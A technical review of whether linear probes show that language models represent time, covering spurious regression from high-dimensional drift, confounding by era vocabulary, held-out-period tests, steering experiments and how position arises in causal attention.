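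Principal components depend on the same table of dot products, min(*s*,*t*), after the mean is subtracted, and the eigenvectors of that centered table are cosines. Each coordinate of the walk follows a different path, but all of them have most of their variance in slow waves. Principal component analysis combines thousands of coordinates, so their individual irregularities average out and the slow waves remain.

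The first component is half a cosine wave, which moves in only one direction over time and so puts every date in the right order. Its squared correlation with time is 96/π⁴, or 0.986. The second component is a full wave. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, with the earliest and latest dates at its two ends. Any sufficiently high-dimensional drift should produce an arch like this, so the arch is very little evidence that a model represents time.

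The spacing of the dates is slightly more informative. The first component of a pure random walk is a cosine, which is flat at its ends, so the first ten of 100 dates cover only about 2% of its range, while the middle ten cover about 16%. Even spacing would therefore count against a pure random walk, but not against a walk with drift, which also gains a constant amount at every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that the first component of a long walk with drift lies along the direction of the drift.

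Economists ran into this problem when they used principal components to find the common causes, or factors, behind large collections of economic series. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components account for nearly all the variation in nonstationary data that have no common factors. The standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also wrongly indicate that there are a few.

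The economist Harald Uhlig had come across the effect earlier, in a discussion of a study of 245 quarterly series. Uhlig generated unrelated series with similar persistence and found that their components explained about as much of the variance as those of the real data. Onatski and Wang (2024) recount in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* that the results were so similar that Uhlig first suspected a coding error.

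This does not require exact random walks. Onatski and Wang extended their result to series that return to their mean very slowly, and Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, warn that stationary series can also produce spurious factors when the sample is short and the serial correlation is strong. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the problem is worse in high dimensions. A slowly mean-reverting process that starts at its mean first moves away like a random walk. In one dimension it would keep returning to the mean, but in very many dimensions it settles at a fixed distance and wanders around a sphere of that radius.

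They studied the training of neural networks, where the vectors are a network's weights at successive points in training. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift. The high-dimensional path of the weights during training would therefore look orderly in a plot, whether or not the network stored anything about the order of its data.

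### What a penalty changes

A probe with a substantial ridge penalty no longer fits the training dates exactly. In the random-walk example, the penalty trades off the errors against the sum of the squared rises. Because the target is already a straight line, this changes the predictions only within about √λ dates of either end. With λ = 100, the predictions are off by up to 10 dates at the ends and nearly right in between, and the R² on the 100 dates is still about 0.99.

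Cross-validation would not choose so large a penalty anyway. When it leaves out a single date, the neighbouring dates remain in the training set, and interpolating between them works best with almost no penalty. If the data had one vector per date, the leave-one-out procedure that Gurnee and Tegmark use for names would therefore select a probe that follows the drift as closely as possible.

Penalties also do not guarantee reliable weights. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2022), in *On the impact of serial dependence on penalized regression methods*, examined an upper bound on the error in the weights of a penalised regression. The bound is proportional to λ/γ, where γ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the regressors' correlation matrix. A small eigenvalue means that some combination of the regressors hardly varies, so its weight is hard to estimate from the data. If any two regressors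 have a sample correlation of *c*, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 1 − |*c*|. Accidental correlations between independent regressors therefore loosen the bound.

Tonini and colleagues illustrated this with ten independent series of 100 values each, repeated 5,000 times for several strengths of autocorrelation. As the autocorrelation increased from 0 to 0.95, the largest accidental correlation rose and the smallest eigenvalue fell. For series of this length, Kendall's formula gives a single accidental correlation a standard deviation of 0.1 without autocorrelation and roughly 0.4 with an autocorrelation of 0.95. Ten series form 45 pairs, and a large accidental correlation can occur in any of them.

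The bound applies to the weights, not the predictions. If the regressors are nearly redundant, two probes can predict dates equally well with very different weights. This matters little to a researcher who only wants to know whether dates are decodable, but much more to one who treats the weight vector as the model's own direction for time and modifies activations along it.

The penalty affects shared-trend confounding differently. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses regressions in which each observation has a core feature that determines the target and a spurious feature that only correlates with the core one. In a photograph of a boat, the boat is the core feature and the blue water behind it is the spurious one. The paper measures how strongly the predictions still follow the original label after an unrelated core feature, such as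 a truck, replaces the boat.

Without a penalty, and with enough observations to determine all the weights, the regression learns no spurious correlation on average. A penalty on large weights changes this, because splitting the weight between the core feature and a correlated spurious one makes the penalty smaller. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is still increasing with the penalty. If the core feature of an activation is a date and the spurious one is period vocabulary, tuning the penalty strength λ on held-out names will tend to produce a probe that uses some of the vocabulary, because this improves its predictions.

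Their proof assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover drift along a text. But together with the random-walk example, it suggests that no value of λ deals with both problems. A very small penalty lets a probe interpolate along a random path, and a larger one makes it more likely to rely on whatever else changes with time.

### An ordering is enough

The interpolation argument applies to any vectors that can be ordered so that nearby vectors are similar, whether or not the order is time. The vectors could represent animals ordered by size, or cities ordered by distance from the equator.

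Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, developed the theory for places on a map. Their basic model is Lévy-Brownian motion, a random surface *L* in which the difference between two places has a variance equal to the distance between them. For places *s* and *r*, measured from a fixed origin, the covariance is

$$E[L(s)L(r)] = \tfrac12\left(|s| + |r| - |s-r|\right)$$

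On a line that starts at the origin, this reduces to min(*s*,*r*), as for the random walk. For example, places at distances 3 and 7 have a covariance of ½(3 + 7 − 4) = 3. Along any straight line across the map, the surface is an ordinary Brownian motion.

Müller and Watson proved that regressions between independent surfaces of this kind behave like regressions between independent random walks. They illustrated the problem with simulated surfaces over 722 US commuting zones. Economists often group observations by state when they compute standard errors, to allow for similarity between neighbours, but the false findings persist. A review, *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), describes the result as the spatial counterpart of Phillips's theorem.

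Müller and Watson note that the "locations" in this theory can stand for an economic characteristic as well as a geographical place, with the distance between two locations measuring how much the characteristic differs. A year of death can serve as a location. They also show that spurious regression can persist when the drifting component is small compared with independent noise, because a regression on a smoothly varying quantity averages the noise away.

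### Four shapes of data

How much of this applies to a probe depends on how many vectors it has for each time and how many separate paths they come from.

A researcher might average a model's activations over all the newspaper articles from each month, giving one vector per month, and try to predict the month from that vector. The random-walk example applies directly. The monthly averages form a single path, however many articles went into each one, and a random split leaves every held-out month between months used for training. Drift alone can then produce a nearly perfect score. Averaging makes this more likely because it removes the differences between articles that would otherwise obscure the path.

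Data sets of historical figures contain many names from the same period, each with its own activation. Success on held-out names shows that the probe hasn't merely memorised accidental features of the trained names. But activations may still wander over time in a way that all names from an era share, for instance because the vocabulary around them changes from one generation to the next. The probe could then date a held-out name from 1650 by its similarity to trained names from 1645 and 1655.

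Differences between individual names do little to prevent a spurious fit. Suppose that the average activations for 100 dates follow the random walk above, with ten training names per date. Suppose also that each name lies 10 units from its date's average, the same as the distance between the first and last dates. If this scatter spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along the probe's direction is only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16 units. The path covers about 10 units in that direction. After allowing for overfitting, the typical error for a new name is about two dates, and R² is above 0.99. Real scatter is concentrated in fewer dimensions, so actual scores would be lower.

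The main threat to these probes is therefore shared-trend confounding. The path could be a succession of topics, places and naming customs that the probe has learned to order.

Thousands of tokens from one document still provide only one path. If the activations drift like a random walk, holding out random tokens is as uninformative as holding out random dates. A document of 8,000 tokens has more positions than a 4,096-dimensional probe has weights, so the probe can no longer fit every training position exactly, but by Phillips's theorem it can still come very close to a straight line.

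Limited memory is much less of a safeguard here than it is with a single regressor. Suppose that each of the 4,096 coordinates is an independent stationary series with autocorrelation φ, and that the researcher leaves out one token at a time from a text of 100 tokens. An almost unpenalised probe then places a token at a fraction

$$\frac{2\varphi}{1+\varphi^2}$$

of its true distance from the middle of the text, except at the two ends. With φ = 0.9, the fraction is 0.99 and R² is about 0.999. Even with φ = 0.5, where the correlation between tokens five apart is only 0.03, the fraction is 0.8 and R² is about 0.94. (These figures are again an original calculation.) The probe needs only the two neighbouring tokens to resemble the missing one, and with thousands of independent coordinates, a modest resemblance in each is enough to identify them. A single coordinate with φ = 0.5 would have an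 R² close to zero.

A probe for position usually trains on many documents, each with its own path through activation space. If the documents are few and short, the probe may have enough weights to fit each path separately. It will then do well on held-out tokens from the training documents but badly on new documents. With many more tokens than weights, the documents' separate drifts largely cancel, as they do for a probe with a single weight.

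Changes that documents share do not cancel out. News reports tend to open with the main event and academic papers to end with conclusions, so the topic of a passage is a clue to its position. A probe that uses this clue will also succeed on new documents of the same kind. For a large collection of texts, the danger is therefore a shared trend rather than accidental drift, and testing the probe on documents with a different structure would be more informative than testing it on more documents of the same kind.

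## Probes for the dates of people, works and events

Most of the evidence that language models represent dates comes from three data sets that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled. The first lists historical figures, with only about the 350 best known from each decade of death. The second lists songs, films and books with their creators, as in "Stephen King's It". The third contains *New York Times* headlines from the desks that cover current events. The table gives the R² of linear probes on held-out entries, at a layer 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model.

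| Data and target | Entries | Period | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Each creator's works are all in either the training data or the test data, so a probe cannot date a song merely because it was trained on others by the same band.

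R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks did barely better than linear probes, and on headlines in the 7B model they did worse (0.467). Asking for the date before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the world and not just a huge collection of superficial statistics.

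### Leaving out a century

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe might merely add up membership features, such as one for each country. A probe for dates could do the same with one feature for each century. To test this, they held out one century of historical figures at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and applied it to the held-out century. For works they held out one decade at a time, and for headlines one year.

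The predictions were scored by proximity error. For each person, this is the share of all predictions that are closer to the person's true date than the person's own prediction is. For someone who died in 1650 and whose predicted date is 1700, the proximity error is 0.12 if 12% of all predictions fall between 1600 and 1700. Random predictions average 0.5.

In the 70B model, leaving out the century raised the average error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The error rose from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The increase was much larger for places, where leaving out a whole country raised the error on the world map from 0.071 to 0.164.

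This test rules out the simplest version of the worry. If the model had a separate feature for the seventeenth century and nothing else that varied with time, a probe trained without anyone from that century would have no weight for the feature and would give everyone in the century the same date. But a feature that responds to anything between 1550 and 1750 would let the probe place the missing century between its neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of features with other boundaries could pass their test.

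A probe can also easily fill in a missing century in the middle of the record, since even a probe trained on a random walk can interpolate across a gap almost perfectly. The data cover about 30 centuries, and only the first and last have training data on just one side. If the error in each of those two rose by 0.06, they could account for an average increase of 0.004 on their own. The published averages do not show whether this happened.

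Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole types of entry out of the probe's training data. In the 70B model, the error for historical figures did not change, but the error for works rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although their predicted order remained good. Songs, films and books are unevenly spread over the period, so a probe trained on some types can put entries of another type in the right order and still date them all too early or too late.

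### Components and neurons

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a great deal, so Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the largest principal components of the activations. With few components, the predictions were in roughly the right order, but a high R² required many more. They concluded that the model represents time explicitly and that the probe uses the extra weights to convert the model's scale into calendar years. The order alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because any high-dimensional drift over time is ordered by date along its first principal component.

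Gurnee and Tegmark next looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, a test that did not depend on a fitted probe's predictions. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward network reads one direction in the activations and writes along another. One of the neurons they found, in layer 19 of the 7B model, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works.

They then gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending in "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron's activation at a range of values. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer. The experiment shows that the neuron can influence a date, but not that the model normally obtains dates from the direction the probe found.

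Gurnee and Tegmark also set two time neurons to zero, one at a time. For each neuron, they listed the ten Wikipedia passages in which this most damaged the prediction of the next token. Only two of the twenty tokens are digits of a year. Most of the others belong to the title of a song or album, for example after "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". A neuron that tracks dates would help the model recall which album a 1993 single came from, but so would one that responds to early-1990s pop music.

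### How far word associations go

Barenholtz reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 with averaged word vectors, which cannot tell apart two people who share a name. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles linked with it. The table compares both kinds of vector with the activations of two language models on the 4,707 test figures who have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

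| Vectors | R² for year of death | Median error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of the words in the name | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per person | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.82 | 84 |

The person vectors give a higher R² than Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model, and an R² statistically indistinguishable from that of Llama-2-7B. So once the person has been identified, fixed associations between people and words are enough to reproduce the probe's score.

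The comparison favours the person vectors in some respects. Llama-2-7B has to identify each person from the name, whereas each person vector is already assigned to a particular person. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which covers the same famous people as the data set. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that associations can suffice, rather than as a fair comparison with Llama-2-7B.

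The language models clearly outperform averaged word vectors. On the larger set of 7,316 test figures with a GloVe vector, Llama-2-7B reaches 0.78 and GloVe 0.50. Averaging the model's own input vectors for the tokens in each name reaches only 0.52, so combining the tokens does not explain the difference, and the remaining gain comes from the layers above.

Barenholtz also removed the part of the activations that a linear map from word vectors could predict. This removed at most a third of their variance, but lowered Llama-2-7B's R² from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33, depending on the word vectors. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. Most, but not all, of the information the probe uses is therefore available from the words in the name.

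### Century labels or a noisy timeline

According to Barenholtz, the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting people into the right century. Centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in years of death, so a predictor given only each person's century has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and true years is at most 0.14 for any of the vectors. This looks like a serious problem for the idea of a timeline, which should put 1610 before 1690.

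A short calculation, which is not Barenholtz's, suggests otherwise. Suppose that a probe does read a continuous timeline, but with a lot of noise: each prediction is a linear function of the true date plus an error of the same typical size at every date. If *w* is the share of the variance in dates that lies within centuries, the correlation within a century is

$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + (1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

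Here *w* is 0.004. For Llama-2-7B, R² is 0.78, so the second term in the denominator is 0.282 and the correlation is 0.12. The last column of the table gives the result for each kind of vector.

| Vectors | R² | Correlation within centuries, as reported | Correlation expected from a noisy timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
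| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per person | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The match is close. A probe that recovered only centuries would have a correlation of zero, and with more than 7,000 test figures, 0.12 is about ten standard errors above zero. The correlations are low because typical errors are about a century or longer, which makes it hard to order people who died a few decades apart.

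Another of Barenholtz's results is consistent with this. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for that person's century raises R² from 0.78 to 0.94. A noisy timeline would give 0.95, because averaging over many people removes the noise and leaves only the error from the regression pulling its predictions towards the overall mean.

These results do not favour a timeline in the model over the vocabulary of an era as the explanation. Vocabulary changes gradually, so a probe that reads vocabulary would also produce a noisy continuous scale. GloVe averages fit the formula as well as the language models do, and nobody claims that GloVe has an internal timeline. The fit does count against a set of sharp century labels.

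Barenholtz also subtracted from each activation the part that could be linearly predicted from the person's century. R² then fell to 0.01 or less in both language models, although the subtraction removed under 4% of the activations' variance. But a true timeline would fail this test too, because almost all the variation in dates is between centuries.

After Barenholtz removed the centuries, a new probe on Llama-2-7B still ordered people within centuries with a correlation of 0.13. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered the correlation to 0.03, while an equally large removal in random directions left it at 0.13. So the little ordering within centuries that the probe can find in the model overlaps heavily with word associations.

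### The first and last periods

A harder test leaves out periods at the ends of the record, where a probe can't interpolate. Barenholtz divided the figures into five consecutive blocks of about equal size and left out each in turn. The table shows the median error in years for each omitted block.

| Years of death left out | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 647 | 538 | 509 |
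| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 204 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 138 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 210 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 413 | 328 | 337 |

The first and last blocks are by far the worst for every kind of vector. In the three middle blocks, Llama-2-7B does almost as well as it does on randomly held-out names, where its median error at the same layer is 101 years. Over all five blocks together, its R² is 0.19, compared with 0.78 for a random split.

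A noisy timeline would also do badly at the ends, because a regression pulls its predictions towards the mean of its training dates. This effect is probably not the whole explanation. Such a timeline would have an overall R² of about 0.6, according to a rough calculation from the block boundaries, the spread of the dates and the noise implied by an R² of 0.78.

If the probe had dated everyone in the modern block to 1814, the last year in its training data, the typical error would have been about 100 years. Llama-2-7B's median error was 337 years, so the probe must have dated many people who died in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to well before 1814. One possible reason is that dates follow a curve through activation space, so a direction fitted to one period is wrong for the next.

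The language models still score higher here. GloVe has an overall R² of −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16, and the person vectors, which had matched Llama-2-7B on random splits, −0.27. Something in the language models carries over to unseen periods a little better than fixed associations do. Barenholtz tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the 70B model might do even better.

### What the scores leave open

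The high scores on random splits recur in language models from different developers, and to some extent in word vectors trained on other collections of text, so chance drift cannot explain them, which leaves shared-trend confounding. One reading is that the model computes roughly when each person lived and stores the result. Another is that the activation for a name contains associations with armour, steam engines or television, which the probe converts into a date. Barenholtz claims that decoding accuracy and success on held-out names are consistent with both readings, not that language models lack a timeline.

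Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for such cases. The floor is the R² that a chosen set of simple inputs already achieves, and the ceiling is the R² that the full input allows. The probe's score is then the share of the gap that it covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

With GloVe averages as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, Llama-2-7B covers (0.78 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 56% of the gap. With the person vectors as the floor, it would cover about 10%. (These figures come from applying the formula to Barenholtz's results and are not Garg's.) The person vectors are a stricter floor than the scale calls for, because a floor should use only part of what the model receives, and the model does not receive the person's identity. Still, the two results show how much the score depends on the baseline.

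### Why years form a curve

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of where representations of dates come from. They start from how often two words appear near each other. If they do so twice as often as their separate frequencies would suggest, their association is about log 2, or 0.7, and if they do so only as often as chance, it is zero. For words that name years, such as "1914", the association depends mainly on the gap between the years and shrinks exponentially as the gap grows:

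$$C(\Delta) \propto e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$$

Here Δ is the gap and σ sets how quickly the association fades. Word embeddings learn vectors whose dot products approximate these associations. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of such vectors are waves along the timeline, with the slowest wave first. The components form smooth curves when plotted against each other, and a linear probe can recover the year by adding up the waves. They confirm this with word vectors from Wikipedia, training probes on 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and testing them on 60 others. The activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B model for the prompt "In the year" followed by a date form a similar curve.

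An exponential association has the same form as the autocorrelation of a stationary series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a shock, with φ equal to $e^{-1/\sigma}$. Thousands of independent coordinates drifting this way would have the same dot products between years as vectors that encode what each year co-occurs with, so the two cases give the same plots and the same R² on held-out years. Only a new draw can distinguish them, because the drift would be different, whereas the associations would return in any large collection of similar text.

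The curve's shape also depends partly on what the text discusses. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted every association between months from their statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "hurricane" connect them indirectly. Ten such words were enough to produce the circle. If years work the same way, a model could build a representation of time from the vocabulary of each era, and the question is whether it does so and uses the result.

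### Features for decades and single years

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, revisited the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama-2-7B, keeping 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020. Modell's method searches for the functions of the year that a linear probe can predict best, whereas an ordinary probe is trained to predict the year itself. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year.

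After a rotation that makes the first five functions as simple as possible, they roughly separate the decades, but their R² on test data is only 0.34 to 0.44, about half that of the year. Clean membership features for decades would be at least as easy to decode as a date that a probe had to assemble from them, so the lower R² suggests a continuous scale whose noise blurs neighbouring decades.

Modell also tested whether the model uses the curve. Modell added a vector for a chosen year to the activation at the end of a title and recorded which release year the model then gave. This shifted the answers towards the chosen year with some success, most strongly at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Release dates remain just as decodable in those later layers, so a probe can read a date from a layer where changing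 it no longer affects the answer. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale and treats historical periods as a continuous path along which one can steer a model's output.

Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed that models combine reference points at several levels of detail, and suggested looking for them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, sparse autoencoders do find features for calendar years. Small dictionaries contain few features for individual years. Larger ones contain more, but most of their calendar features respond to ranges of years. Features for people and events also fall into rough chronological order along the direction that orders the year features. For example, features for Saddam Hussein, Barack Obama and Donald Trump appear in that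 order. The order is far from perfect, though, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same point.

The boundaries between features for ranges of years may come from the autoencoder, so these features do not show that the model divides time into periods. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how an autoencoder can cover a continuous curve with many separate features, like tiles. It studies this with autoencoders trained on points from a circle, which has no natural divisions.

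### Designs with one vector per date

Some newer studies use designs in which drift alone could produce the result. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, in five languages and three date formats, and fits a linear readout of the year. With 35 years and thousands of dimensions, a readout can fit any set of distinct averages, so its in-sample R² means very little. The study also examines whether the steps between consecutive years share a direction. This is a better test, because the steps of a high-dimensional random walk are nearly perpendicular.

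In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered texts by date without fitting a probe. They used commercial text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones to get an axis, then ordered every other text by its position along that axis. They report that this recovers the chronology of US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and they also applied it to daily averages of news articles from 2020 to 2025.

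To check that the axis was more than high-dimensional noise, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen days, once sorting the days by date before forming the axis and once leaving them unsorted. They argued that if the axis really reflected time, only the unsorted version should fail.

A random walk would also pass this check. The dot product of its vectors for days *s* and *t* is about min(*s*,*t*). With day 1 as the early text and day 100 as the late one, day *t* gets a score of about *t* − 1, which rises linearly with time. With days 30 and 70, the score is zero up to day 30, rises until day 70 and then stays level, so it still increases with time overall. If the two days are in random order, the axis points backwards half the time and the average correlation is zero. The controls rule out noise that is independent from day to day, but not drift in the news.

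In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to rate how similar pairs of years are, covering every year from 1525 to 2524. The scale that best fitted most models' ratings is finest around 2025 and becomes logarithmically coarser with distance from it, much as human perception compresses large quantities. They fixed the centre at 2025 instead of estimating it, but a separate method placed it between 2010 and 2024 in the five models with a clear result.

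They also found neurons that respond more to "Year: 1-8-7-4" than to the same digits after "Number". In one layer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logarithm of the distance to 2025 accounts for 76% of the variance in these neurons' average response to past years. But this only weakly supports the logarithm in particular, because it compares two smooth curves over 500 consecutive years in the layer where they agree best, and many other smooth curves would also fit well. The ratings are better evidence because they are part of the models' behavior. Independent text-embedding models have a similar structure, which suggests that much of it comes from the training text.

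### The year that a model acts on

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating a year that a model uses. It gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present- and future-tense verbs. The first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was" shows which year the model implicitly treats as the present. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, that year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

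In OLMo2-7B, an openly documented model, they found a single direction that controls the choice of verb tense. They copied the component along that direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, and checked whether the tense changed to match. It did when they copied the component at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. The same procedure found no such direction in a model with random weights, and randomly chosen directions did not change the tense. This is much stronger evidence than a high R², because it shows that the model's output depends on the direction.

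Even so, the direction is not purely about time, since in early layers the exchange also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers unrelated to dates. The direction also seems to come from simple associations between years and tenses. In OLMo2's training data, counts of how often each year appears in a sentence with each tense imply a present year, which shifts between the two stages of pre-training just as the model's does.

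The model also has more than one "current year". When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models gave that year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the models' verb tenses shifted to it in only 1.7%. A probe trained to predict one of these years could therefore score perfectly and still be wrong about the other.

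## Probes for position and elapsed time within a text, and for training order

Chance drift can carry over from one token of a text to the next, though not between the names of historical figures. Each activation depends on all the tokens before it, and neighbouring tokens have almost the same context. Drift is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the success of a probe that predicts a token's position, though how serious depends on how activations change over the text.

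### How activations change along a text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured the cosine similarity of activations (their dot product after scaling each to length one) for tokens 5 to 20 places apart. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with texts from the Pile, a large public collection. In a stationary series, the similarity would depend only on the gap between the tokens. Here it also depended on how far into the text the tokens were, so the activations are nonstationary.

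They also estimated how many directions the activations at a given position occupy. The estimate uses activations from many different texts at the same position *t*, each scaled to length one:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\text{average over pairs } i \neq j \text{ of } (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}$$

If the activations are spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product is 1/10 and the estimated dimension is 10. The estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the tokens' activations within each text.

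A nonlinear probe can use changes in the spread of activations across positions to predict position, but a linear probe needs the average activation to change. If the average is the same at every position, the activations have no linear correlation with position across texts, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on new texts.

In a third measurement, a weighted sum of the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Some overlap is unavoidable, since 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for 22%, and activations from an unrelated text would account for somewhat more.

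Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, isolated the part of the activations that is particular to each text. They first subtracted the average activation at each position, which removes any signal for position that is the same in all texts. They then defined the autocorrelation of layer ℓ at a distance of τ tokens as

$$c_\ell(\tau) = E\left[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T\right]$$

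where $\phi_T$ is the activation at the last token, scaled so that its squared length averages one. In five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, the autocorrelation grew with depth. It disappears within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest it levels off and stays at about the same value across the whole text.

This flat tail comes from an offset shared by all tokens in a text, which could reflect the topic, for example. The tail vanished when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's average activation. The remaining autocorrelation grew through the first half of the layers and then stopped growing.

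Features from sparse autoencoders show the same pattern. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature stays active for an average of 1.1 consecutive tokens at the bottom of the network and 1.8 higher up. After shuffling, the average stays between 1.1 and 1.3. Removing a single long-running feature from the activations lowered the autocorrelation during its run by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the texts, while removing a briefly active feature changed it by less than 1%.

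With the same scaling, the autocorrelation of a random walk would be $\sqrt{1-\tau/T}$, which falls to 0.71 halfway back through the text and to 0.5 three-quarters of the way back. (This comparison is original to this report.) The flat tail suggests instead that each text has its own level, with short-lived fluctuations around it. One such coordinate would rarely fit position well by accident, so the average R² of 0.44 for a random walk probably overstates the accidental fit of a single coordinate in a trained model. But with thousands of coordinates, a correlation of only 0.5 between neighbours can be enough for a probe to place a held-out token between the tokens on either side of it, as the earlier calculation showed.

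### Where the position signal comes from

Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so the activations contain position from the start. Many newer models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. This affects how strongly tokens attend to each other but adds nothing directly to the activations. A few models have no position encoding, and probes can still recover position from their activations.

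The explanation is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose that an attention layer gives equal weight to every token so far, and that the tokens' vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Its output at position *t* is then the average of the first *t* vectors. For two positions *s* < *t*, the outputs have lengths 1/√*s* and 1/√*t* and a dot product of 1/*t*, so their cosine similarity is

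$$\sqrt{s/t}$$

The outputs at positions 100 and 110 have a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. Nearby outputs are alike because they average almost the same tokens.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found this pattern in small six-layer models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, they compared pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one was also more similar to it. Before any attention, this was true about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer, it was true 97% to 99% of the time in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones.

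According to an earlier theory, models without positional encodings store position in the norm of the activations, which shrinks as attention averages over more tokens. Zuo and colleagues found that the norm is a much poorer indicator of position in trained models. In one of their examples, the norms in the last layer were in the reverse of the predicted order.

The averages in the calculation above are a random walk divided by the number of steps. Causal attention can therefore turn a sequence of unrelated tokens into a drifting series before any training. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw signs of this in a small model trained on artificial data. Until training removed it, every layer above the token vectors had a positive autocorrelation that did not depend on distance, just as the dot product of 1/*t* does not depend on *s*.

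The drift does not help a probe predict position in a new text, because the direction of the drift depends on the tokens. The length of the average vector is the same function of position in every text, but a linear probe cannot compute a vector's length. If every text begins with the same special token, that token makes up 1/*t* of the average at position *t*, and a linear probe can recover this fraction. The fraction hardly changes after the first few hundred tokens, so over 8,000 tokens, the best linear function of 1/*t* predicts position with an R² of only about 0.01.

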